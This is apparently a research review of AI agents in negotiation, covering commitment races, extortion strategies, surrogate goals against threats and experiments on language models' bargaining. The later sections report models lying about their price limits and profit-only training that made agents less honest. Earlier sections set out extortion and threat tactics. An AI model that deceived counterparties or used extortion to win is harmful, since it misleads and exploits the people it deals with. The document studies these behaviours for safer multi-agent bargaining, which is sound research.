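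In the car sale, rushing to commit can be each agent's best choice and still leave both worse off. Suppose each agent can either lock in $1,500 immediately or wait. If both rush, there is a 40% chance that neither sees the other's commitment in time and the deal fails. Otherwise, each is equally likely to be first and get $1,500, while the other gets $500. Against an agent that rushes, rushing is worth 60% of the $1,000 average, or $600, while waiting is worth $500. Against an agent that waits, rushing is worth $1,500, while waiting is worth $1,000. Both agents therefore rush, and each expects $600 instead of the $1,000 it would get if both waited. If the chance of a failed deal were above 50%, waiting would be the better response to a rushing agent, and the game would be Chicken again.

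A sensible agent might refuse to reward such tactics. If it is known to turn down anything below an even split, nobody gains by committing to a hard demand against it. But refusing is itself a commitment, and two agents may disagree about what split is fair. If the buyer's agent considers $1,100 its side's fair share and the seller's agent insists on a $1,000 share, they still lose the deal.

Another objection is that very capable agents would find a technical solution. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that an agent can resist the other side's influence by committing before modeling the other side's reasoning in detail. An April 2025 update acknowledged a potentially fatal flaw in this argument, but maintained that the solution might work in a weaker sense, by keeping a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster. A waiting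 period before commitments become binding might also help by giving both sides time to notice a clash and back down. But each side might then hold out until the last moment, hoping that the other withdraws first.

The worry rests on reasoning about hypothetical agents. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo called his claims "vaguely stated and weakly held", although he later added that the post had stood the test of time. The worry applies more to agents that can inspect each other's code than to agents that can only exchange messages and so cannot prove a commitment.

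### Partners who meet again

A supplier and a retailer who negotiate every month can each retaliate later if the other bargains too hard, whereas a private car seller will probably never see the buyer again. The prospect of retaliation should discourage exploitation, but one party can also use repeated dealings to enforce an unequal split, as Press and Dyson (2012) found in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*.

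They analyzed a prisoner's dilemma that the same two players repeat indefinitely. In each round, both choose to cooperate or defect, much as the car buyer and seller chose to be open or conceal. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose the supplier wants her average gain over the 1 point from mutual defection to be three times the retailer's. The general condition is

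*s*ₓ − *P* = χ(*s*ᵧ − *P*)

where *s*ₓ is her average score, *s*ᵧ is his, *P* is the payoff from mutual defection and χ is the extortion factor, here 3. She can enforce this by looking only at the previous round and cooperating with the probabilities in the last column below. A "gain" is a player's score for the round minus 1.

| Previous round | Her gain minus 3 × his gain | Chance that she cooperates next |
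|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only she cooperated | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only he cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson's proof uses determinants, but the table shows why the strategy works. Her chance of cooperating starts at 1 if she cooperated in the last round and at 0 if she defected, and she then adds 1/26 of the number in the middle column. Over a long series of rounds, her switches into and out of cooperation must balance, so these adjustments average zero. The numbers in the middle column must therefore also average zero, which makes her average gain three times his, whatever he does.

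He can still choose how much there is to share. If he always cooperates, she ends up cooperating in 7 of every 11 rounds. Her average is (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11, or about 3.73, and his is (7 × 3)/11, or about 1.91. He would get 3 if both always cooperated, but 1.91 is the most he can get against this strategy. Remembering more than the last round doesn't help him. She can't set the extortion factor too high, because that would push his score down to 1 even if he cooperated, and he would have no reason to cooperate.

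A retailer who simply adjusts his behavior to raise his own score will drift toward full cooperation and make the supplier richer. Press and Dyson contrast him with a player who realizes that the supplier could change her strategy. That player can refuse to cooperate, which hurts them both, in the hope that she will settle for less. This works only if she is paying attention. If she has left a fixed program running, he lowers his own score and gains nothing. Pricing software that learns only from its own profits would be an easy target for such a program.

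#### How well extortion works

Two extortioners do badly against each other. If each enforces a gain three times the other's, both can only score 1, the payoff from mutual defection. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (2013) found that extortioners play only a temporary role in large evolving populations. An extortioner also does less well against a partner that refuses to bend. *Outlearning extortioners* (2023) examined such "unbending" strategies, against which an extortioner who adapts to earn more learns to play fairly.

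*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested extortion on people. Sixty students each played 60 rounds against a computer program, without being told what they were playing against. Some programs were extortionate, and others were generous, meaning they were designed to encourage cooperation but not to outscore the student. The payoffs, in euros, were one tenth of Press and Dyson's.

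The extortionate programs outscored their human partners but earned less than the generous programs did. The strongly extortionate program averaged €0.192 a round, about half of what it would have earned if people had always cooperated. The strongly generous one averaged €0.237. Overall, the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. People cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with extortionate programs and in 67.7% with generous ones. A student who cooperated 10% less with the strongly extortionate program lost €0.011 a round but cost the program €0.029. More than half of the participants said afterwards that a wish for equality had affected their decisions.

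That result may not carry over to people who know they are dealing with software. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), people knew they were playing against a computer and had longer to learn. They cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and the extortionate programs earned more. More than half of the extortionate programs eventually averaged more than the payoff from mutual cooperation. People may care less about fairness when no other person profits from the unfairness, or they may have had time to work out which choices earned them the most. Customers who deal with an openly artificial agent for months would also know it is software and have time to learn.

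Whether extortion succeeds also depends on the balance of power and on incentives. Press and Dyson's retailer cannot leave, whereas a real one might switch suppliers. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016) gave some players the power to replace a partner. Those who used extortion averaged 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1 cents, while those who didn't use it averaged 22.1 cents. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), extortion paid only when players earned a bonus for beating their partner. The partners resisted at their own expense, but the extortioners did not relent. A firm that rewards its negotiating agent for beating the other side, rather than for profit, could create the same problem.

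### Making failed threats less harmful

A threat adds a promise of harm to a demand. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who tells her competitor Bob that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. If Bob refuses and she carries out the threat, she wastes $100 and he loses customers.

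Bob could tell his AI agent to ignore all threats, but Alice may not believe that it will, or may already have committed to carrying out her threat. Bob could instead give his agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal of preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money, and make the agent care about this exactly as much as it cares about preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same as running the advertisements and is just as likely to make Bob's agent give in. If the agent refuses, she burns $100 and Bob's business is unharmed.

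Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* compares the extra goal to a honeypot, a decoy that draws attacks away from a real target. For the decoy to work, Alice must believe that Bob's agent cares about the burned money. She must also find the new threat at least as attractive as the old one, and Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* identifies private information as an obstacle. If the advertisements would really cost Alice only $60, she has no reason to threaten to burn $100 instead. Even if the two threats are equally attractive, she may still choose the harmful one. To discourage this, Bob can make his agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, but that changes how it bargains with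 anyone who overlooks the surrogate goal.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can treat ordinary and surrogate threats alike, using models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, which newer ones have since overtaken. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally severe surrogate threat to burn money, and compared how often a model gave in to each. Training the model further on examples and using a three-prompt method both worked much better than explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt. In the three-prompt method, a model detected a surrogate threat, rewrote it as the ordinary threat, and answered the rewritten version without access to the original. This method had the fewest side effects on other tasks.

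In preliminary trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as one to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to instruct them not to give in to the pointless ones before running the test. The experiment shows how an agent might respond to a surrogate threat, but not whether a real threatener would choose to make one.

#### A safe Pareto improvement, step by step

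Surrogate goals are a special case of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves no party worse off, however they would have bargained without it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative, who chooses whether to demand the desert or yield, and whether to send the army or only the country's leader. Sending the army is better for a country whatever the other does, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. If both countries send their armies and demand the desert, they fight a war, and each gets a payoff of −3.

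The countries can avoid the war as follows:

1. They work out which moves the representatives would consider by default. Since going unarmed is always worse, each representative would either demand with the army or yield with the army.
2. Both countries tell their representatives to leave the army at home and choose only between demanding and yielding.
3. They also tell them to treat two unarmed demands as if the result were worth −3 to each country. In reality it is worth 1 to each, because no war follows.
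4. The representatives now face the same choices and the same scores as in the armed game, so they should demand and yield exactly when they would have done so before.

| Choices of countries A and B | Default result | Result with the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| A demands, B yields | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| A yields, B demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

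Neither country has to predict what its representative will do or agree on a fair division of the desert. But the argument assumes that the representatives never choose a move that is always worse than another, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Each country's instructions must also be public and binding, and must apply only if the other country gives matching instructions. Otherwise one country could invade an unarmed neighbor, with payoffs of 5 for the invader and −5 for the victim.

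In Oesterheld and Conitzer's scheme, the representatives have to treat a harmless result as a disaster. Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe a version in which the representatives can bargain over real payoffs. The players choose labels that have no effect by themselves, and a binding contract turns each pair of labels into moves and payments. In their example, a version of Chicken, every payoff becomes half the original plus 2.5. A crash that was worth −9 to each player is now worth −2, while the winner still gets 5 and the loser gets 3 instead of 1. The structure of the players' incentives is unchanged, so they should choose as before.

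The money for these gains comes from a valuable outcome that the players would never reach by default. The car sale has no such outcome, because every result except a failed deal splits the full $2,000. For cases like this, Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose selling an outside party a contract whose payout depends on the labels the players choose.

#### Why agents might refuse

Making conflict less harmful can backfire if the agents respond by taking more risks. Suppose that two hard demands in the car sale lead to a lawsuit that costs each side $500. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each now makes a hard demand only a third of the time, one negotiation in nine fails, and each side expects about $833. If the parties replace the lawsuit with a harmless substitute and bargain with that in mind, they are back in the original game, where a quarter of negotiations fail and each side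 expects only $750. If they keep bargaining as though the lawsuit were real, one negotiation in nine still fails, but neither side loses the $500, and each expects about $889.

The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore discusses a condition it calls participation independence, under which an agent makes the same demands whether or not its counterparty joins the arrangement. Agents may also disagree about which safe improvement to adopt, and would then have to bargain over that too. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies programs that bargain as usual but, if their demands clash, switch to an outcome that is better for both. According to the Center, the paper identifies conditions under which each agent would choose such an arrangement for its own benefit. These include assumptions about what agents believe about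 counterparties that opt out. The agents must also be able to verify how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments.

Two shopping agents that see only each other's messages cannot do this. A marketplace that runs both agents could perhaps check their instructions and enforce the conditions, if both principals trusted it. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that such transparency is also risky, because agents that can verify each other's cooperative commitments can verify aggressive ones too, which makes hard demands more credible and more tempting.

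## Experiments on whether models turn what they know about the other side into strategy

In game theory, a party that learns something about the other side immediately makes the best use of it. Researchers have tested whether language models do the same by giving them such information, or a chance to infer it, and then tracking their offers. An agent engages in strategic exploitation only if it infers the other side's position, plans its moves based on that inference and gains as a result. In simulations published up to August 2026, models often inferred the other side's position but rarely completed all three steps.

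### Knowing what the buyer wants

Cosentino and colleagues had copies of Qwen3-235B, a 2025 model, negotiate car deals with ten terms. For each negotiation, they drew random weights to set how much each side cared about each term. An informed agent got a list that sorted the other side's wishes into critical, important and flexible. Its prompt also told it to use the list to demand something for every concession and offer just enough for the other side to accept.

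In the results below, from 100 negotiations per condition, 0 is the worst deal a party could accept and 1 is its ideal deal.

| Who got the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained 0.069, which is more than three times the standard error and so unlikely to be chance. The seller's loss of 0.044 is less certain, but the seller clearly got no advantage from knowing what the buyer wanted.

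The agents did take in the information. A second language model read each agent's reasoning and extracted the agent's beliefs about the other side. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important terms and the direction that side wanted, such as a lower price. Informed buyers were more than 70% accurate by the middle of the negotiation, which mostly shows that they had read the prompt. Uninformed agents also did better than chance, so the models could infer some priorities from the conversation alone.

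### Concessions that earned nothing

To find out what agents did with their beliefs, Cosentino and colleagues compared each offer with the same agent's previous one, after rescaling the terms to a common range:

concession = sum of max(0, *d* × Δ)

own gain = average of sign(*θ*) × Δ

Here Δ is the change in a term, and *d* is +1 or −1 depending on which way the agent thinks the other side wants that term to move. The sum covers the terms where the agent's reasoning mentions what the other side wants. The average covers the agent's own most important terms, and the sign of *θ* shows which way the agent wants each one to move.

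Suppose a seller cares most about price, trade-in value and warranty. He thinks the buyer wants the car early, so he moves delivery by 0.2 in the buyer's favor and raises the price by 0.15. His concession is 0.2 and his own gain is 0.15/3, or 0.05.

When the agents made concessions, their own gain in the same offer was typically near zero or negative. When only one side had the list of the other's wishes, that side tended to get less for its concessions. Sellers generally moved toward what they thought the buyer wanted, in effect using the list to choose what to give up, while buyers moved away from what they thought the seller wanted.

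This measure misses concessions that the other side returns a turn later, but the final contracts show the same pattern. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior got almost the same price as sellers who did not (a difference of less than $1,000). The final price also depended much more on the first price either side proposed than on how much each side cared about price.

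The prompts may explain some of this generosity. Both agents had instructions that making a deal was important, and their prompts in later turns included the line "CONVERGE toward a deal!" An agent with those instructions might make concessions even if it could plan better. But the sellers gave things away without getting anything back even though the same prompts also included a rule against it.

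The researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, another 2025 model. When only the seller had the list, the buyer's score rose by 0.070 and the seller's fell by 0.016. DeepSeek's buyers were more accommodating than Qwen's, so the finding about sellers is more reliable. With both models, the results meet the first part of the test for strategic exploitation but not the other two.

#### Why a template for trades did not help

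In a further experiment, Cosentino and colleagues made both agents fill in a template before every offer, naming something to concede, something to demand and a package combining the two. This reminder should have helped if the agents knew what to trade but forgot to ask for anything in return.

When both Qwen agents were informed, the template barely changed how efficient the deals were. The average distance between a deal and the nearest one that neither side could improve without hurting the other was 0.053 without the template and 0.058 with it. Failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, which could be chance with 100 runs in each condition. Without the template or the preference lists, the average distance was 0.084, so the lists helped more than the template did. The models could therefore use information about each other to find better deals, even though the better-informed side didn't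 get the benefit.

One exchange shows how the template could fail. The buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller then offered to include accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each package made sense alone, but the seller's undid the buyer's, and neither agent had planned for the other's reply. Because both sides used the template, the experiment doesn't show whether an agent that plans its trades would beat one that doesn't.

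### Hidden demand and known impatience

In the car experiment, the researchers told the models the other side's priorities, whereas *When LLM Agents Negotiate* gives agents a private fact to infer and a public one to use. A supplier makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether to expect demand for about 80 units or about 40. The supplier knows only that the two are equally likely. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds. Both prompts include how much each side's gains shrink with every round of delay.

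In the main experiment, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated with copies of themselves 2,160 times. The models ranged from GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025. Variations on the design brought the total to 9,840 negotiations.

#### The benchmark

The study compares the models with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each party makes its best move given its beliefs and updates those beliefs correctly after every offer. If the buyer goes first, the size of his order reveals his demand, and the two agree immediately. If the supplier goes first, she offers a contract that only a buyer with strong demand would accept. A buyer with weak demand turns it down and proposes a small order, which she accepts in the second round. In this equilibrium, agreement takes 1.25 rounds on average.

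A buyer with strong demand can earn less by posing as one with weak demand. He may want to pose because the supplier would then think there is less profit to share. The most profit the two sides can share is about $2,161 with strong demand and $961 with weak demand. If each side gets half, an honest buyer with strong demand makes about $1,080, while one who poses gets 40 units for $1,680, resells them for $2,400 and makes $720.

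Lying becomes worthwhile when the buyer is in a weak position. If he is so impatient that he would get only 13% of the surplus, he earns $281 by being honest and $364 by pretending to have weak demand, assuming that the supplier takes 87% of the surplus she believes exists. In equilibrium, a buyer who really has weak demand may order slightly less than the best quantity, which makes imitating him less profitable.

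#### What the models did

The models reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and achieved 95.4% of the best possible surplus before delay penalties. They took 2.98 rounds on average, more than twice as many as the benchmark. After the delay penalties set in the prompts, they kept only 66.2% of the best possible surplus, compared with 96.4% in the benchmark. A round between two programs takes seconds, so a real firm might not lose that much. But the agents' instructions were to maximize their gains after these penalties, and the agents fell well short.

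Suppliers' opening offers caused part of the delay. Suppliers proposed an average of 60.5 units, about halfway between the two levels of demand, rather than a contract designed to find out which buyer they faced. When buyers opened, they ordered an average of 77.8 units with strong demand and 41.6 with weak demand, so most revealed their demand honestly.

Buyers with strong demand posed as having weak demand in an average of 13.8% of their turns, and buyers with weak demand posed as having strong demand in 1.3%, according to a language model that classified their messages and private reasoning. In theory, buyers with strong demand should pose most when they are very impatient, but they did so in only 9.2% of turns then, compared with 17.8% when both sides were patient. The study describes these rates as approximate, but the pattern suggests that the models imitated a known trick without working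 out when it would help them.

The models also made limited use of impatience, even though both prompts stated each side's discount factor, which is lower for a less patient party.

| Buyer's discount factor | Supplier's discount factor | Buyer's share in the benchmark | Buyer's share with the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51% | 52% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 25% | 51% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13% | 40% |
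| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91% | 71% |

A supplier facing a moderately impatient buyer could have taken 75% of the surplus but took only 49%, about the same as from a patient buyer. When the difference in patience was larger, the more patient side got a larger share, but the split stayed much closer to even than the theory predicts.

In theory, a buyer should also gain by appearing more patient than he is. The study tested this by changing the discount factor stated in the prompts while keeping the principal's real cost of delay the same. With a real factor of 0.9, buyers using five of the nine models earned more on average when the prompts stated a lower factor, which made the buyer appear less patient. For GPT-5-mini, the gain was 234 payoff units at a stated factor of 0.7. These figures probably overstate the gain, because the study used the same data to choose the best setting and to measure its benefit.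 Still, they are hard to reconcile with agents that bargain as Rubinstein's model predicts.

#### More capable models made fewer mistakes

The providers' top models achieved 98.9% of the best possible surplus, mid-tier models 96.4% and the weakest tier 91.0%. The top models took more rounds than the weakest, 3.25 against 2.75, but they never accepted a contract that lost money. The weakest tier accepted such contracts in 19.2% of its deals, mostly with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models in the study without a reasoning mode. In one case, a buyer offered $2,400 for 40 units that would bring in about $2,161 and said this left a small profit. An error like this benefits the other side even if that side uses no strategy.

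The main experiment shows weak planning but doesn't settle the other two parts of the three-part test. It doesn't compare a supplier who knows the buyer's demand with one who doesn't, so it can't show how much a supplier gains from inferring that demand.

### Habits that do not depend on the opponent

The supply study also found that the split of the surplus varied with the company that made the model. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, buyers got 40% of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. With Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, they got 91%. Qwen3-Max's tendency to favor the buyer hurt it as a supplier against GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, where it kept only 27% of the surplus.

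Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, found similar habits in four small OpenAI models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini. Each negotiated with itself over a house 100 times. The asking price was $240,000, the seller's limit was $225,000 and the buyer's was $235,000, and neither side knew the other's limit. To describe how each side moved from its opening offer, the researchers fitted the curve

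*y* = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*)

where *y* is the offer in round *x*. The function tanh traces an S shape between −1 and 1, so offers move slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. The middle of the curve is at *d*, and *b* is half the total distance covered. For example, a seller who starts near $235,000 and ends near $225,000 has a *d* of $230,000 and a *b* of $5,000. The value of *a* sets the speed of the concessions, and *c* affects when they come.

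Most of the movement happens within about 1.32/|*a*| rounds. Over *T* rounds, the share of the negotiation outside this burst is

rigidity = 1 − 1.32/(|*a*|*T*)

If *a* is 1 and the negotiation lasts six rounds, rigidity is 0.78. Human buyers in an earlier experiment scored 0.64, so they held firm for most of the negotiation and conceded in a short burst. GPT-4.1-mini's buyers scored 0.008, so they conceded almost continuously. These scores are rough because negotiations averaged only five or six rounds and each curve has four parameters to fit.

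The prices are firmer evidence. People typically settled at $230,000, halfway between the buyer's and seller's limits. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole surplus. The other two models' prices also favored the buyer, but less strongly.

Shah and colleagues then varied the two sides' bargaining power. In one version, the seller was in no hurry and had plenty of interest from buyers. In another, the buyer's family needed a home quickly and had found no other house. With details of the house and recent local sales in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six scenarios, even when the seller was strong. GPT-4.1-nano's was at least $233,800 in all six, even when the buyer was strong. o4-mini's median price moved the wrong way, falling from $235,000 with a weak seller to $226,300 with a strong one. Some models also invented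 outside options.

The prompts may have caused some of the fixation on $225,000. Those for strong and weak buyers give it as the buyer's target price, and it is also the seller's limit. A buyer that opens there may be following its instructions rather than failing to judge the situation. But the buyer's instructions don't explain why a strong seller accepted the same price as a weak one. The agents failed the planning part of the test, since even their own bargaining positions had little consistent effect on the price.

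### Whether newer models would plan better

Simulations let researchers set both sides' limits and rerun a negotiation with one fact changed, which is hard to do with real deals. But when a simulation finds no strategy, it shows only that the model tested didn't use one with the prompt it was given. Pairing a model with a copy of itself can also hide its strengths. As a buyer, Gemini 3 Pro got an almost even split against itself, but 67% against GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max.

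Newer models have overtaken all of those tested here, and there is some evidence that bargaining skill improves with general ability. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the top models posed as the other type of buyer more often than the weakest did, and as buyers they took more from very impatient suppliers. Gemini 3 Pro also adjusted its concessions to the balance of power. As a buyer against other companies' models, it gave up about $7.60 a unit when it was the very impatient side and $2.10 when the supplier was. Qwen3-Max gave up between $5.50 and $6.70 in every patience setting. Gemini's behavior comes closest to strategic exploitation in these studies, but its prompt stated the supplier's impatience, so it didn't have to infer it. Shah and colleagues claim that better models do not negotiate better, but they tested only four small models from one company, which is too narrow a sample to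 support that claim.

A model may also have more usable knowledge than its offers suggest. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in simple matrix games, a poker game and a word game with a hidden impostor. They trained a simple statistical tool to read facts about the opponent from the model's internal activity. In most cases, these readings were more accurate than the answers the model gave when asked. Acting optimally on them would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games, but adding them to the prompt did not consistently improve play. In the matrix games, the model could reply only with the letter of its move, so the results may understate what a model can do when it has room to reason.

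Training can change bargaining behavior quickly. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), a small model acting as a buyer initially opened at 95.6% of its limit on average, and 62% of its opening messages gave away its limit or budget. After reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behavior, it opened at 36.1%. In a sample negotiation from *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a trained buyer with a $56 budget offered $30 and claimed, "I can go no higher." The supplier, whose cost was $23.24, sold at $30.

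Given these results, we can't safely assume that newer or specially trained agents will bargain as weakly as the models in the earlier studies. But the results don't prove that the agents exploited the other side strategically, because stubbornness alone can get better prices. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and Xiao, 2026) uses a task that depends more on inference, in which a seller negotiates with several buyers at once, each with a secret budget. The trained seller learned to start with a high price, probe for the buyers who could pay more and close deals with them. It captured substantially more surplus than leading general-purpose models.

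## Experiments on lying and believing between bargaining models

In 2017, researchers at Facebook trained small neural networks to divide books, hats and balls with a partner who valued the items differently. The training rewarded each bot only for the value of the items it got. Some bots learned to feign interest in an item that was worthless to them and later give it up as if making a concession. In NegotiationArena, a set of bargaining games that Bianchi and colleagues released in 2024, models earned more against GPT-4 when prompted to act desperate. Shah and colleagues put the gain from such behavioral cues at up to 20%.

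Facebook's bots found their trick by pursuing a reward, while the models in NegotiationArena followed an instruction. A model can also say something false by mistake, and a judge who reads the transcript may take the mistake for a lie. The cause matters because a firm can stop lies it told an agent to tell by changing the instructions, but lies that come from an ordinary profit goal are harder to prevent. Later experiments have found many false statements of all these kinds, but much weaker evidence that such statements get the model a better deal.

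### When one side knows both limits

Miceli-Barone and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 4,561 bargaining scenarios and ran their experiments on ten of them, all involving cheap groceries and household goods. For a kilogram of rice, they drew the seller's minimum price at random between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's maximum between $2.10 and $3.00. A price of $2.10 always suits both sides, so no deal has to fail, unlike in Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed-offer game. The models reached a deal in at least 97.5% of negotiations in every condition.

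The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-9B, each against a copy of itself. All five were recent when the paper came out in May 2026. Each model negotiated 80 times in each of four conditions: both agents knew both limits, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or neither did. An agent that didn't know the other's limit knew the range it could fall in.

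The table shows how much of the surplus the uninformed side got when the other side knew both limits, counting a failed deal as zero.

| Model | Uninformed buyer's share | Uninformed seller's share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

The uninformed side got more than half of the surplus with every model and in both roles, although game theory predicts that the side with more information will take most of it. In the used-car sale, a seller with Claude Sonnet 4.6's result would sell the car for about $8,600 despite knowing the buyer's limit was $10,000. The split was closer to even when the two sides had equal information. Buyers got 50% to 56% when both agents knew both limits, and 40% to 53% when neither knew the other's.

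The informed agents did try to mislead. GPT-5.2 scored each negotiation after reading the messages and both limits, but not the agents' private reasoning. On the honesty scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true, informed agents averaged between 1.01 and 1.26. GPT-5.2 also scored credulity from 0 (the agent ignores or questions everything it hears) to 4 (the agent trusts the other side even against its own interest). Uninformed agents averaged between 2.25 and 2.69, slightly above the neutral score of 2.

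In one sale of a loaf of bread, neither side knew the other's limit. The seller, Claude Opus 4.7, could accept $1.32 but told the buyer, "I can't go below $2.30." The loaf sold for $2.30, which gave the seller 74% of the surplus. The lie may well have increased the seller's profit, but we can't tell from one sale what an honest seller would have earned.

### Why knowing more did not help

Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that informed agents conceded toward the other side's opening price. They think the informed side's claims were not credible enough to move the price, while the uninformed side's opening price went unquestioned because no claim came with it. But the credulity scores don't suggest that uninformed agents were especially hard to fool. Elsewhere, they attribute the prices to costly concessions by credulous agents, which contradicts their own results, since the credulous side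 did better.

A simpler explanation is that knowing the other side's limit made the informed agent open too modestly. Suppose the rice seller's limit is $1.65 and the buyer's is $2.55, so a price of $2.10 would split the surplus evenly. A buyer who doesn't know the seller's limit might open at $1.20, the lowest that limit could be. A seller who knows the buyer's limit might open at $2.55, because asking for more seems pointless. If they then concede at the same rate, they meet at about $1.88, and the buyer gets 75% of the surplus.

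If neither knows the other's limit, the same habit leads them to open at $1.20 and $3.00 and meet at $2.10. If both know both limits, they open at $1.65 and $2.55 and again meet at $2.10. The habit produces an even split when both sides have the same information and favors the uninformed side when only one knows the other's limit. The results roughly matched this pattern.

The paper doesn't test this explanation, but some of its transcripts are consistent with it. In a sale of bottled water, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 buyer knew that the seller would accept $3.03 and still opened at $3.50. The seller, who didn't know the buyer's limit of $4.88, opened at $4.75. They settled at $4.10, which gave the seller 58% of the surplus.

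A preference for fairness can't be the whole explanation. An informed agent that wanted a fair deal could calculate the midpoint and insist on it, but these agents typically ended up with less than half.

The results also don't contradict the theory as clearly as they seem to. The prediction that the informed side wins comes from models in which it can make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer or prove its strength by waiting. In this experiment, both agents named prices at the same time, and waiting carried no penalty until the sixth round. Even so, an agent that knows the other's limit can usually hold out for a price just inside it. These agents rarely did, and they did not profit from having the knowledge that strategic exploitation requires.

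### What the judge counted as a lie

The honesty scores are less precise than their decimal places suggest. In one negotiation over bananas, a GPT-5.2 seller whose lowest acceptable price was $1.20 told the buyer that this was its "bare-minimum". A round later, it falsely claimed that it couldn't accept $1.40. The judge gave it 3 out of 4 for honesty, a score meant for sellers who are open about their limit. Revealing the limit may have been a slip, since it could only weaken the seller's position.

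Other scores are hard to reconcile with that one. A Qwen3.5-9B seller with a limit of $2.08 described $2.65 as the market rate for rice and called an offer of $2.45 "a bit tight". The judge gave it a 0, the score for an outright lie about one's limit, although the seller never named a limit. The judge gave a 1 to a GPT-5.2 seller that could accept 88 cents for salt but said 95 cents was the lowest price that would cover its cost.

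GPT-5.2 was the only judge, and it also scored negotiations between copies of itself. Its average scores are probably good enough to show that informed agents were seldom candid, but they can't show how often an agent lied rather than merely asked for a high price in optimistic language.

### Training an agent for profit alone

None of the prompts in these sales asked for deception, so the false claims must have come from the goal, the role or the model's habits. To study the goal separately, Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward equal to its share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal, with no added reward for lying.

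With each of the two training methods, training the buyer lowered the average price by about 45% of the surplus, which would be $900 on the used car. The buyer's honesty score fell by about 0.35. Training the seller raised the price by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the method, and lowered the seller's honesty score by 0.44 or 0.72. It also reduced the share of negotiations that ended in a sale, by 13 percentage points with one method and 28 with the other.

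When the same trained model played both sides, prices mostly moved in the seller's favor instead of settling on an even split, and more deals failed. In one condition, the two sides' combined gains fell from 90% of the available surplus to 83%. A firm that trains its agent this way may do well against untrained counterparties but lose sales when its competitors do the same.

Profit and dishonesty rose together, but the lies may not have caused the profit. In one sale of salt, a trained seller's opening message said only that it wanted a fair price that would benefit both parties. It asked for $7.00 when the buyer's limit was $6.17, and the salt sold for $6.50. The judge gave the trained seller a 0 for honesty. The untrained model's message had been almost as bland, but its asking price was different.

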